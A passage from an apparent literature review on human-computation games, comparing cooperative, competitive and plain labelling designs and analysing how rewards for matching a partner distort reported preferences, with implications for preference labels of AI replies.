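Goh and colleagues measured what they call accuracy by counting how many listed tags each person typed. This count is closer to a measure of output, and they did not report what share of each person's tags were on the list. Someone who typed 40 tags, 19 of them listed, would score higher than someone who typed 13 tags, 12 of them listed. The experiment therefore shows that the plain program yielded more usable tags in five minutes, but not whether its tags were more likely to be right.

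The rules probably explain much of the gap. A student with the plain program could type five good tags for one image, while the competitive game moved on after the first. Players also felt rushed. One complained about having to be "as fast as the partner", and another lost points to an opponent while thinking of more specific tags. The plain program had the same countdown but no other player to keep up with.

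The cooperative game changed the kind of tag people typed. Goh and colleagues sorted the listed tags into three levels, from colours and other generic words up to specific details. Generic tags made up 27% of the good tags from the cooperative game, compared with 45% from the plain program and 46% from the competitive game. This is surprising, because strangers who need to match might be expected to choose the most general word, as they did in the early version of TagATune. The difference came mostly from cooperative players typing fewer generic tags. They typed an average of 2.32 of the most specific tags, against 1.88 with the plain program, and that difference was not statistically significant. People with up to five boxes to fill may simply have added a colour or two.

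The students liked the games much better than the plain program. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the plain program 3.06 for appeal, the cooperative game 3.94 and the competitive game 4.31. When asked what they liked about the plain program, many answered "nothing". A game could still produce more labels in total if unpaid players enjoy it enough to play for longer. At the rates in this experiment, a cooperative player would have to play about 57% longer to match the plain program's output. That seems quite possible for volunteers, but a single five-minute round can't show whether it happens.

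### Shared scores and separate scores

Players averaged 12.29 tags in Goh and colleagues' cooperative game and 13.67 in their competitive one. The difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the two designs are equally good. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from one tag in favour of cooperation to almost four against it. The games also differed in more than their scoring. Pilot players had found the competitive game too easy, so Goh and colleagues hid its banned words and deducted points from anyone who typed one. Players of the cooperative game could see the banned words and avoid them.

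*Collaboration versus competition* (Siu, Zook and Riedl, 2014) compared cooperative and competitive versions of Cabbage Quest, a game with known answers in which players matched everyday objects with the places that sell them. *A Framework for Exploring and Evaluating Mechanics in Human Computation Games* (Siu, Zook and Riedl, 2017) reports that the versions did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed, and that players found the competitive one more engaging. *Reward Systems in Human Computation Games* (Siu and Riedl, 2016) describes the same experiment as a trade-off, in which cooperative scoring "may yield better task completion results". Both summaries could be fair if cooperative players did slightly better, but by a margin that chance could explain.

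The best evidence in favour of cooperation comes from Gwario, a later game with the same matching task. Gwario looks like Super Mario Bros., except everyday objects replace the coins and players collect the ones that belong to their category. People played either alone or in pairs, with both players side by side at the same screen and free to talk. Some pairs earned a joint score and others separate scores. Siu and colleagues (2017) report that pairs with a joint score were more accurate but slower, while players found the version with separate scores more challenging.

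Gwario, however, did not reward players for agreeing. The game checked each collected object against a stored answer, and in the cooperative version a correct object raised both players' scores. The result suggests that people may take more care when a partner shares the benefit of a correct answer. It provides little evidence about games that check an answer only against the partner's.

The conversations also seem to have helped. In *Design and Evaluation of Intelligent Reward Structures in Human Computation Games*, Siu (2021) found that players who talked about the answers were more accurate, although designers are usually advised to keep partners from communicating. Players chose whether to talk, so the pairs who did may have been more careful to begin with. Still, talking could plausibly help when there is a right answer.

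Suppose that A is right and that each of two players would find it 70% of the time alone. If a player who has the right answer can always convince the other, the pair fails only when both are wrong:

$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$$

If the more confident player always gets their way and confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the pair is right only 70% of the time. Either way, the players always give the same answer, so a match no longer helps the designer tell right answers from wrong ones. Talking can therefore improve the answers while making it useless to filter them by agreement.

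Some designers have tried to combine the benefits of cooperation and competition. Goh and colleagues describe KissKissBan, a game in which two players try to type the same tag for an image while a third tries to stop them. The third player first has seven seconds to list words, and the partners lose points and time if they type any of them. In an evaluation, the tags were more varied than those in data from the ESP Game. The partners still have to match, so the extra variety seems to come from the opponent. However, the comparison used existing ESP data, and differences between the players could also have contributed.

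### What players enjoyed and what they thought of the results

The most detailed comparison of how the designs feel to use is *Does It Matter How You Play?* (2017), by Pe-Than, Goh and Lee, also at Nanyang. They paid 160 students from two universities $20 each to take part. The students' average age was 23, and about four in five played games online. Each student used three phone apps on three separate days, in an order that varied between groups, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Because the same people used every app, differences between groups of people can't explain the results.

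All three apps asked users to write short comments about places nearby, such as a university library, and to rate other people's comments out of five stars. A comment could include a description, tags and photos. The plain app, Share, showed statistics about a user's activity and gave no rewards. In the cooperative game, Collabo, players formed teams to rescue starving virtual pets, which grew stronger as the team added comments and ratings. When a pet recovered, every team member got the same number of points. In the competitive game, Clash, players fought duels to own the pets. A player's strength depended on how many comments they had written, how recent the comments were, how well others had rated them, and a random number.

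The questionnaire covered intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, and the quality of the information in each app. For motivation, Pe-Than and colleagues relied on self-determination theory, which holds that an activity is motivating when it satisfies three needs: autonomy (acting by choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). For information quality, students marked their agreement with statements such as "This application provides accurate information" on a scale from 1 to 5.

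| Average rating | Collabo (cooperative) | Clash (competitive) | Share (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.29 |
| Competence | 3.43 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Relatedness | 4.02 | 3.40 | 3.01 |
| Accuracy | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.45 |
| Completeness | 2.93 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Relevance | 2.80 | 3.12 | 3.44 |
| Timeliness | 3.03 | 3.08 | 3.19 |

Both games made students feel more capable and more connected than the plain app did. Cooperation had its largest effect on relatedness, where Collabo scored a full point above Share. Competition raised competence the most. Neither game improved on the plain app for autonomy, and Clash scored lower, perhaps because players felt they had to do whatever would win the next duel.

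The quality ratings went the other way. Students rated the plain app's information as the most accurate, complete and relevant, and they rated Collabo below Clash on accuracy and relevance. Timeliness ratings did not differ significantly. Pe-Than and colleagues analysed the answers as if 480 different people had given them, which usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

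But these are opinions about quality, and nobody checked whether the comments were true. Students may have been right that they wrote better comments without a pet to feed. They may also have trusted a serious-looking app more than one full of cartoon animals, even if the comments were equally good. Users' star ratings of individual comments would have been somewhat closer to a measurement, but Pe-Than and colleagues did not use them to compare the apps.

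The earlier experiment with images, which also counted the results, is a reason to be careful with such opinions. Students rated the games as more useful than the plain program for producing tags, with averages of 3.82 and 3.98 against 3.10, although the plain program had produced far more good tags. The comparison is imperfect, because usefulness is not the same as accuracy and each student had tried only one program.

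If Collabo's comments really were worse, the way it shared out points may be one reason. A member who wrote one careless comment earned as much as a member who wrote five good ones, while in Clash a player's own ratings counted towards winning. The ESP Game leaves less room for this kind of free-riding, because a player who types nothing can't match. Pe-Than and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people might have tried harder in a team of friends.

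The same team had found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment. In *The effects of collaboration and competition on players' perceptions* (2015), Pe-Than, Goh and Lee report that 95 participants perceived the output of a competitive content-sharing game as more accurate than that of a cooperative one. The cooperative game did better on one kind of enjoyment, which the researchers call behavioural. The agreement between the two experiments makes it more likely that players see cooperative output as less accurate than competitive output, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

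### Rewards and stories without a partner

Some of what cooperative games achieve may come from points, rewards and variety, which a designer can also offer to people who work alone. Siu and Riedl tested two ways of giving rewards in a game called Cafe Flour Sack. In each task, the player saw a recipe and four ingredients, and dragged the suitable ones into a bin. After every five tasks, players earned currency for one of three rewards: a higher place on a leaderboard, clothes for a cartoon chef, or the next part of a story. One version let players choose the reward and the other assigned it at random. Both versions used the same tasks, and players had no partners and only simulated rivals on the leaderboard.

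The 78 players were half students and half workers from Mechanical Turk, and all had to play for at least 20 minutes. Players who chose their reward scored 0.723 on average, where 1 means sorting every ingredient correctly, and players with assigned rewards scored 0.696. Those who chose were also about a second faster per task. The whole improvement in score came from the students, who scored 0.725 with chosen rewards and 0.670 with assigned ones. The Mechanical Turk workers scored about 0.72 in both versions.

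A single extra choice on the screen may have raised the students' accuracy by more than five percentage points. If a cooperative game beat a plain form by the same margin, that would not prove that cooperation was responsible, since such games usually add new rewards as well. The finding needs repeating, however, because Siu and colleagues (2017) later described this experiment as showing no difference in task results, which doesn't match the figures that Siu and Riedl had published. This mismatch is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2017 paper's brief account of Cabbage Quest.

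Choosing a reward did not make the work less boring. Siu and Riedl gave players a button to press when they would have quit without pay or course credit. Sixty-two of the 78 pressed it, most often because the tasks were repetitive, and they did so at about the same time in both versions. Siu and colleagues review other research on a location-sharing game, in which points and badges had similar effects and participants found both more engaging than a plain version.

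A comparison from Syracuse University shows how a more entertaining game can attract people who don't care about the task. The university's Citizen Sort website offered two single-player games for classifying photographs of moths. In Happy Match, players sorted the photos by features such as the shape of a spot, and earned points for correct answers on a few photos that experts had already classified. In Forgotten Island, a science-fiction adventure, players explored an island and solved puzzles, and answered the same questions about moths to earn money for equipment. If they got one of the experts' photos wrong, they received a warning and lost a little of the money.

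In *Exploring Data Quality in Games With a Purpose* (2014), Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang found almost no difference in accuracy between players of Happy Match and Forgotten Island. The 289 Happy Match players they analysed were right 80.6% of the time, and the 81 Forgotten Island players 80.2%. But some Forgotten Island players cheated, answering very quickly, and their accuracy fell to chance. The researchers saw no cheating in Happy Match, where a careless player would gain only a low score.

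A small difference appeared with more players. In *Gamers, Citizen Scientists, and Data*, Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang compared 1,500 players of Happy Match with 842 players of Forgotten Island and found accuracies of 79.2% and 77.5%. The gap was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. It closed when they dropped everyone below 60% accuracy, which removed 2% of the Happy Match players and 9% of the Forgotten Island players. This doesn't show that the games were equally good, because removing the least accurate players was bound to help the game that had more of them. It does show that a small group of players caused the gap, and that gold questions can identify them. The cheats also tended to pick the first of the seven options every time, which designers could spot even without an answer key.

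People chose which game to play, and most had heard of the site through science magazines and citizen-science projects. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from the games or from the kinds of people each game attracted. The scoring was also generous because it accepted any answer that was possible for the species in the photo.

Enjoyment was a poor guide to how much work people did, so a game that people praise after an hour in a laboratory may still collect fewer labels than a simpler one. Prestopnik and colleagues describe a separate laboratory study in which 29 self-described gamers greatly preferred Forgotten Island. Online, 78% of those who opened the moth version of Happy Match made at least 20 classification decisions, compared with 34% for Forgotten Island. About half of Forgotten Island's visitors left before classifying anything, because the story comes first. Those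 who did contribute were more likely to come back on another day, but the most devoted players were in Happy Match, where some returned on about 60 different days.

### What the comparisons leave untested

None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding agreement. Goh and colleagues came closest, but their cooperative game gave many more points for a match on a listed tag than for any other match, so players had a reason to be right as well as to agree. Gwario gave points only for correct answers, and in Collabo the team shared points without having to agree.

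None of the tasks asked for a preference either. The tasks about images, recipes, moths and shops all had answers that a researcher could write down in advance. Comments about places leave more room for opinion, but Pe-Than and colleagues asked for useful descriptions and did not measure the quality of what people wrote.

Several of the findings each depend on a single experiment. Goh and colleagues found that the plain form produced more usable labels, Gwario found higher accuracy with a joint score, and Cafe Flour Sack found a benefit from choosing a reward. There is better evidence that people enjoy games more than plain forms, since this result appeared with different tasks and different students, though the two main experiments came from the same university.

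| Study | Task | Effect on measured accuracy or output | Effect on enjoyment or amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Tagging images | Good tags in five minutes: plain 19.24, cooperative 12.29, competitive 13.67 | Students liked both games more than the plain program |
| Siu and colleagues (2014), Cabbage Quest | Matching objects with shops | No significant difference between cooperative and competitive scoring | Competitive version more engaging; similar speed |
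| Siu, Gwario | Matching objects with shops | Joint score more accurate than separate scores | Joint score slower; players preferred playing in pairs to playing alone |
| Pe-Than and colleagues (2017) | Commenting on places | Not measured; users thought the plain app most accurate | Both games better for competence and relatedness |
| Pe-Than and colleagues (2015) | Sharing content by phone | Not measured; users thought the competitive game more accurate | More behavioural enjoyment in the cooperative game |
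| Siu and Riedl | Matching ingredients with recipes, alone | 0.723 with chosen rewards, 0.696 with assigned ones | Faster with chosen rewards; similar number of tasks and similar boredom |
| Prestopnik and colleagues | Classifying moths, alone | 79.2% in the points game, 77.5% in the adventure | 78% of players reached 20 decisions in the points game, 34% in the adventure |

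## What happened when cooperative games collected preferences?

In 2009, teams from Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft and Yahoo each published a game in which two players scored by choosing the same option. The choice, between photographs, image search results or web pages, was at least partly a matter of taste. Two of the games collected millions of choices, and at Microsoft one group of players' choices predicted another group's quite well. But none of the teams asked similar people the same questions without a reward for matching, so their results don't show whether the reward made the labels better or worse.

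### Guessing which picture a stranger prefers

Players of Matchin click on whichever of two pictures they think their partner will prefer, and both score if they choose the same one. Shulman's *The Player* describes the game early in its development, when von Ahn was working on it with the graduate student Severin Hacker and the programmer Michael Crawford. Von Ahn planned to use the data to teach computers about beauty. Puppies and babies were near the top of the ranking. After the game's release in 2008, tens of thousands of people played it and made millions of choices.

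Matchin shows two players a pair of images and rewards them for correctly predicting which one a random person would prefer. Its designers chose this question deliberately, although Carnegie Mellon University announced the game as one in which players judge which image is more appealing. A player who likes picture B but expects most people to like picture A should therefore click on A. Yet Janssens explains in *Ranking Images on Semantic Attributes using Human Computation* that when both players choose the same picture, the game treats it as the more beautiful one. The matches can therefore hide a minority taste, as can raters' answers when developers ask them what most people would prefer.

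In *Human Computation*, Law and von Ahn list image preference among the successful uses of output agreement, but they also point out that an ESP Game player's best strategy is to type common words. A picture that nearly everybody finds pleasant is the equivalent of a common word. This may partly explain why puppies and babies did so well, though people may also just like them.

The designers compared several ways of turning choices between two pictures into a ranking of all of them. One was Elo, the system for rating chess players, which Luon, Aperjis and Huberman mention in a later paper on ranking. Elo treats each picture as a player and each choice as a game. The winning picture takes points from the losing one, and more of them if the loser had the higher rating. In its usual form, Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, so a picture that beats another 70% of the time should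 end up about 147 points ahead of it. Janssens says that Matchin used TrueSkill, a system for rating online gamers that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. He doubts the comparison with chess, because skill depends on practice and a player has to keep competing to hold a rank.

Elo and TrueSkill give each picture one score for all players, so they treat a preference for the less popular picture as noise. The designers also developed a form of collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products. It predicts a person's next choice from the choices of people who have chosen similarly, which works only if players differ in consistent ways.

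Matchin's players differed in consistent ways. The designers could predict a player's gender with high probability from the player's choices among a specially selected set of images. If everybody had correctly guessed the majority's taste and chosen accordingly, men and women would have made the same choices. The data therefore reflected some individual taste, even though players were supposed to judge somebody else's. Some players may have ignored the instructions and clicked on what they liked, or they may have used their own taste to guess a stranger's.

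The data could still have greatly understated how common minority tastes were. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women play, and that 90% of the men and 50% of the women prefer picture A to picture B. If everyone clicks on the picture they like, B gets 30% of the clicks, and five out of six of those come from women. If only one player in five does so, and the rest click on A because they know it is more popular, B's share falls to 6%, but five out of six of those clicks still come from women. With enough pairs of pictures, a program could still work out a player's gender from data that made B look much less popular than it was.

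### Choosing the best picture for a search

Microsoft's game, Picture This, had a more practical aim. Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009), in *Learning Consensus Opinion*, wanted to know which pictures people would most like to see for a given image search query. Clicks are a biased guide, because a result's position affects whether people click on it, and nobody can click on a picture that the search engine didn't show. Showing users pictures that may not be relevant might drive them to a competitor, but players of a game can judge such pictures without making anyone's search results worse.

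In each round, both players see a query, such as "microphone", and the same pictures in different orders. Each player selects the picture they think fits the query best. The first round has three pictures. If the players choose the same one, each gets one point per picture shown, and the next round has one more picture, up to nine. If they choose differently, they get no points and the next round has one fewer picture, down to two. The game ends after two minutes or when the pair reaches 100 points. Signed-in players can exchange their points for T-shirts, music, software or computer hardware.

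Unlike Matchin, Picture This asked players for their own opinion, but it still rewarded them only for matching. Bennett and colleagues assume that players will be honest because an honest answer is a good way to match. That is plausible for "microphone", since most people have a similar idea of what a good picture of one looks like, but less so for players who know their taste is unusual. Players rewarded for matching do best by guessing the majority's opinion, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues.

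Some players had an even stronger reason to follow the majority. Anyone who couldn't find a human partner within a few seconds played with a robot, which chose largely by how often each picture had won before. To score with a robot, a player had to pick what earlier players had picked. Just under a quarter of the rounds were not between two people. The researchers deleted the robots' choices before analysing the data but kept those of their human partners.

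Because the prizes were worth money, people tried to cheat, and the site had discussion boards on how to do it. As in the ESP Game, players could score by all following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the first picture. That rule would work if both players saw the pictures in the same order, which is one reason Picture This shuffled them. Shuffling also improved the honest players' data by removing any bias towards pictures in a particular position. The game also used random pairing, puzzles that were hard for a program to solve, software to detect bots, and gold questions for which a person had verified that one picture was obviously best. It was still vulnerable because players saw their partner's choice after each round and could ask to play again with the same partner, so a pair could gradually learn each other's habits.

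One defence probably distorted the answers. Players could choose "no good image" if none of the pictures fitted the query, but they got no points for agreeing on it, because otherwise they could have scored by choosing it every time. It made up less than 1% of their choices, perhaps because nearly every round had a good picture. But an honest player who disliked all the pictures had to give up any chance of points to say so, while picking the least bad one might still earn some. A cooperative game for comparing AI replies would have the same problem with ties, or with an option to reject both replies. If players earn points for agreeing on "tie", they can choose it every time, and if they earn nothing for it, they have a reason to invent a preference.

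### Why the players agreed half the time

The published data cover 427 queries and 34 days of play. They include about 18 million preferences between pairs of pictures, derived from about 5.2 million choices by players. Picking one picture out of four implies a preference for it over the other three, and Bennett and colleagues also counted the choice as a preference over "no good image".

Human partners chose the same option in about 50% of rounds, compared with about 28% expected from random clicking, so most players were paying attention. The 50% rate is a poor measure of how similar their tastes were, because the rules of the game push it towards one half. Pairs get more pictures to choose from when they keep agreeing, which makes agreement harder, and fewer when they keep disagreeing, which makes it easier. About two-thirds of the rounds also used pictures that had done about equally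 well so far, because these rounds were more informative. The rate can't be compared with the usual rate of a little over 70% among raters of AI replies, because those raters always chose between two options.

### Keeping or discarding the answers that didn't match

The most useful result for preference labels comes from a test of agreement filtering. Bennett and colleagues permanently assigned each signed-in player to one of two servers. They used the choices from one server to train models that ranked the pictures for each query, and tested how well the models predicted choices on the other server. Almost nobody contributed choices on both servers, so a model could do well only by learning preferences that the two groups shared.

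They compared three models. The frequency model scores a picture by how often it won when it appeared. The pairwise model is the Bradley–Terry model, the formula developers use to train reward models. The third, which other researchers first used to predict moves in the board game Go, takes into account which other pictures were in the round. They trained each model twice, once on all the players' choices and once on only those that matched a human partner's. The table shows each model's errors as a fraction of the errors from assuming players would choose the picture that Microsoft's search engine ranked highest.

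| Model | Trained on matched answers only | Trained on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.3713 | 0.3504 |
| Pairwise (Bradley–Terry) | 0.3451 | 0.3335 |
| Go | 0.3408 | 0.3325 |

All three models made fewer errors when they learned from all the answers than from only the matched ones, although the best model improved by only about 2%. This happened even though the test should have favoured filtering, because the researchers considered matched answers more trustworthy and tested the models only on those. If people preferred picture A to picture B by 70–30, about 84% of the matched answers would favour A, and a model would get little credit for predicting how many people preferred B.

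However, the unfiltered training set was also much larger, with 2,599,531 choices against the filtered set's 537,651 records, each of which represented two players who had agreed. The researchers also trained the models on smaller portions of the unfiltered data. When trained on the first week's 657,705 choices, the two better models made just over 2.5 times fewer errors than the search engine. When trained on the 537,651 matched records, they made nearly three times fewer. So a matched record seems to be more useful for training than a single unfiltered choice, as one would expect if a match is evidence that two people were paying attention.

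A developer who could buy matched or unmatched labels at the same price should buy the matched ones. But matched labels take more work to produce. In Picture This, each matched record required more than four choices by human partners. Once players have made those choices, the developer loses information by throwing the unmatched ones away.

A comparison of two AI replies would provide only part of that information. Suppose two players see eight pictures of microphones, and one chooses the third while the other chooses the fifth. They disagree, but both have rejected the other six, and a model can learn from that. With only two options, a mismatch always means one vote for each, which shows that people are divided but can't help a model work out which option is more popular.

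The experiment also tests only the effect of filtering out answers that didn't match. Every player was trying to match, so the reward for agreement also influenced the unfiltered answers. If that reward had persuaded most of the people who preferred B to choose A, keeping all the answers would not reveal their preference for B.

### How the players compared with editors

Microsoft's editors had already rated pictures from 60 of the 427 queries on a five-point scale. Bennett and colleagues checked whether the pairwise model put pictures in the same order as the editors did, using the 27,299 pairs in which the two pictures had different ratings. They report that Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.67.

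It isn't entirely clear how good this result is. Kendall's tau is usually the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. By that definition, the game and the editors agreed on about 84% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But elsewhere the paper describes tau as the percentage of pairs in the correct order, which would mean they agreed on only 67%. The researchers conclude that the game's data were quite in line with the editors' judgements, but they don't report how well the editors agreed with each other.

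When the game's result differed from an editor's judgement, the researchers often thought the game's result was right and the editor had made a mistake because they didn't know the subject. They call this evidence early and anecdotal. It is still a reasonable argument for asking many people, though not for making them partners, since among hundreds of players some will recognise a minor celebrity or a type of aircraft that a particular editor doesn't.

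### Rankings that already contained the judges' scores

Yahoo's game, Thumbs-Up, was much smaller. Dasdan, Drome and Kolay (2009) released it to engineers inside the company, and within a week 52 of them had played 1,223 games using 20 search queries. Two randomly paired players saw a query and images of two web pages, and scored if they chose the same page as more relevant. Comparisons of two AI replies use the same format. Players took just under 15 seconds on average, a short time to compare two web pages. Almost all players agreed with their partners in more than half of their games, which shows only that they did better than chance.

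The researchers used the players' answers to put five web pages in order for each query. They then scored each ranking using ratings that professional judges had given to the pages. The score, called discounted cumulative gain, adds up the ratings and gives less weight to pages further down the list:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{5}\frac{g(r)}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

Here $g(r)$ is the judges' rating of the page in position $r$. The first page's rating counts in full, the second at 63% and the fifth at 39%. Ranking the pages by the judges' ratings gives the highest possible score.

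Dasdan and colleagues report that two of their methods for combining the players' answers came within 1% of that maximum and beat a major search engine by up to 8%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that a cooperative game can match professional judges, because one of the methods uses the judges' ratings to build a ranking that the same ratings then evaluate. It multiplies the players' answers by the change in the judges' ratings that would result from swapping two pages. The other method got an identical score. Its printed formula simplifies to that of a third method, which scored lower, so the formula probably contains a misprint, and this method may also have used the judges' ratings.

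The third method used only the players' answers, and it scored within 1% of the search engine. So a week of play by some engineers produced rankings about as good as the search engine's, at least for these 20 queries. This result is less impressive than it may seem, because even the worst method, a standard way of combining rankings called the Kemeny rule, scored only about 13% below the best.

The third method is a compromise between keeping unmatched answers and discarding them. It counts disagreements, but divides them between the two pages in proportion to the agreements. Suppose 100 pairs of players compare pages A and B, and 70% of people prefer A while 30% prefer B. On average, 49 pairs match on A, 9 match on B and 42 disagree. The method gives 84 points to A and 16 to B. Counting the disagreements gives the comparison more weight in the overall ranking but doesn't change the ratio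 between A and B, so B still gets about half the support it really has.

### Agreement without a reward for it

People can agree a good deal on subjective questions even without an incentive to agree. Janssens tested CollaboRank, a system for ranking pictures, with 21 people aged 20 to 25 in a classroom. It wasn't a game, and nobody earned anything for matching other people's answers, though he suggests a two-player version as future work. Participants dragged four pictures at a time into order, for example from the most to the least positive facial expression, and completed 1,448 of these tasks in 20 minutes. The system combined their answers into an overall ranking for each of five sets of 50 pictures, and Janssens measured how closely the individual answers followed these rankings.

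| What people ranked | Kendall's tau with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Faces, by how positive the emotion is | 0.745 |
| Surveillance images, by level of threat | 0.628 |
| Textures, by smoothness | 0.591 |
| Films, by popularity | 0.556 |
| Celebrities, by popularity | 0.514 |
| Random answers | 0.212 |

Smoothness is the most objective of these qualities, yet people agreed on it less than on emotions or threats. Janssens suggests that some materials may look smoother or rougher in a picture than they are. Agreement on popularity was low at least partly because the question was ambiguous. Participants argued afterwards about whether "popular" means well liked or well known. A reward for matching might have led them to settle on one meaning, but it could easily have been the wrong one, and rewriting the question would have been simpler.

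*Guess What?* (Riek, O’Connor and Robinson, 2011) describes a later game that also deals with emotions. It was designed to label emotion in videos, because doing this by hand is slow and laborious. These labels fall between facts and preferences. Two viewers may sincerely disagree about whether a person in a video is annoyed, but the person either was annoyed or wasn't, so one of the viewers can be wrong. A match between viewers is therefore better evidence than it would be if they were saying which video they liked more.

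### The experiment that nobody ran

CollaboRank can't serve as a control group for the games because its participants answered different questions about different pictures. Microsoft's editors and Yahoo's judges come closer, since they rated the same items as the players and presumably weren't rewarded for matching. But they were professionals who gave ratings, while the players were amateurs who chose between options under time pressure, so any difference between the two groups could come from the training, the format or the time limit. None of these games involved the outputs of an AI model, although GameLabel-10K, a later collection of game players' choices, does.

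The designers could easily have added a proper control by showing everyone the same pairs and randomly dividing the players into three groups. The first group would say which option they preferred and get the same points whatever they chose. The second would answer the same question but score only for matching. The third would predict their partner's choice, as in Matchin, and also score for matching. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the reward, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the question. If the reward changed a 70-30 split into 80-20, about 290 answers in each group would be enough to detect the change four times out of five, and Picture This recorded more than two million rounds between human partners.

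A change in the split would still be hard to interpret, because the reward could have made people hide a preference for B, or it could have made random clickers pay attention. Asking the players again after the game, with no reward for either answer, would help distinguish these explanations. People who had chosen A only to match would tend to choose B, while people who had started to pay attention would mostly choose A again.

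## What does a reward for matching lead players to report?

Without such an experiment, the best way to predict an agreement reward's effect is to work out which answers earn the most points. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B, and a player who prefers B has a partner who answers sincerely. The player will match 70% of the time by saying A and 30% of the time by saying B. They score more by saying A, however strongly they prefer B, because the points depend only on matching.

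The player's own taste is also evidence about other people's, so someone who likes B has some reason to think that B is more popular than they had assumed. This usually isn't enough to change the best answer. Suppose the player starts out as sure as if they had asked ten people, seven of whom preferred A. Statisticians write this belief about the share of people who prefer A as Beta(7,3), and its average is 70%. The player's own preference counts as one more person on B's side, which turns the belief into Beta(7,4), with an average of

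$$\frac{7}{7+4} \approx 0.64$$

A is still the better answer. A player who prefers B but expects 70% of people to prefer A should answer B only if that expectation rests on very little evidence, equivalent to asking fewer than two and a half people. The honest answer, B, is also better when the player thinks the split is close to even. For example, the player's own preference changes a belief of Beta(5,5) to Beta(5,6), which slightly favours B.

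If everyone reasons like the player with the Beta(7,3) belief, everyone reports A, even though the population is split 70–30 between A and B. These players always match, whereas sincere players would match 58% of the time, so they earn more on average. Everyone saying A is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own strategy, because anyone who switches to B will never match. For the same reason, everyone saying B would also be an equilibrium, although most players prefer A.

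Players with the rarest tastes lose the most matches by reporting honestly. With a 70–30 split, a player who prefers B loses 0.4 matches per question on average by saying so. The loss is 0.8 at 90–10 and 0.02 at 51–49. Players who prefer the popular reply lose no matches by reporting honestly.

### Common words and rare words

Players of the ESP Game face a similar choice between the word that describes a picture best and the word their partner is most likely to type. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (Jain and Parkes, 2008) and the fuller *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) analyse this choice mathematically. In their model, each picture has a list of relevant words, and players know which are more common. A player who makes little effort thinks of a few common words, while one who makes more effort draws on the whole list. Each player then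 chooses the order in which to type their words.

If players care only about matching quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type their most common words first. Low effort is the best choice even when the partner chooses high effort, because thinking of rarer words makes a quick match less likely. Jain and Parkes get this result without assuming that effort is tiring or takes time.

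If players instead care about matching on rare words and not about speed, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium, provided both make the same effort. High effort can also be part of an equilibrium, for instance if word frequencies fall off as steeply as they do in English and the points rise by a fixed amount with each step in rarity. A designer would need to give players enough time and to know which words are relevant to a picture, which is what the game is supposed to find out. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some of the points later, after other players have revealed more of the words. They didn't test any of this on real players, and their model leaves out taboo words.

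Even with taboo words, the labels were easy to predict. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, built a program that played Google's version of the game without looking at the pictures. It used only the taboo words and statistics about which labels tend to occur together. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels" and "vehicle" before matching its human partner on "truck". Over 205 games, the program matched its partner on 69% of all images and 81% of images with at least one taboo word.

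Robertson and colleagues criticise the labels for adding little, not for being wrong. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and more than 10% of the taboo words were colours. A player who recognises an oak has no reason to type "oak" when the partner is more likely to type "tree" or "green".

Google had already tried to fix this by awarding 50 to 150 points for a match, depending on how specific the word was. But the points were only weakly related to how rare a word was. In 95% of cases, the program's best first word was the same whether the goal was to match as often as possible or to score the most points. Google's change was therefore too weak to test Jain and Parkes's prediction about rewarding rare words.

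The order in which people typed their words fits the theory. A player's fifth and later words were typically about eight times less probable than the first, by the program's estimates. However, people may type common words first because those words come to mind first, even if they aren't thinking about their partner. The experiment by Goh and colleagues is some evidence against the theory, because generic words made up a smaller share of the good tags in their cooperative game than with the plain form. The predictable labels are consistent with a harmful effect of the reward, but they don't establish one.

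### When both players know the answer and neither gives it

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, conclude that output agreement elicits common knowledge, whether players give words, numbers or choices. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Someone who recognises a woodcock in a photograph may therefore type "bird", in case their partner can't tell one bird from another. Waggoner and Chen prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that their common knowledge supports, and either would score less by deviating alone.

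This is a serious limitation for preference labels, because a player's taste is private. Two strangers may both know which reply most people like, but neither knows which one the other likes. In the equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen describe, the players would reveal only what they know about popular taste.

Other ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check have related problems. Waggoner and Chen prove that no such scheme can guarantee an equilibrium that reveals more than common knowledge, unless its designer assumes something about what the players know. They also prove that practically every such scheme has equilibria in which players ignore the question, for example by all typing "a" for every image. Designers can try to make these equilibria less rewarding or harder to reach, but they can't expect to eliminate them.

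Players can even reach a worse answer than their common knowledge supports. In Waggoner and Chen's example, two players, here called Amanda and Ben, have to say whether a hidden symbol is a star or a triangle. There are three possible situations. Amanda can tell situation 1 from the other two, so she always knows the symbol. Ben can recognise only situation 3.

| Situation | Probability | Symbol | Amanda's honest answer | Ben's honest answer | What both end up saying |
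|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Star | Star | Star | Star |
| 2 | 0.35 | Triangle | Triangle | Star | Star |
| 3 | 0.25 | Triangle | Triangle | Triangle | Star |

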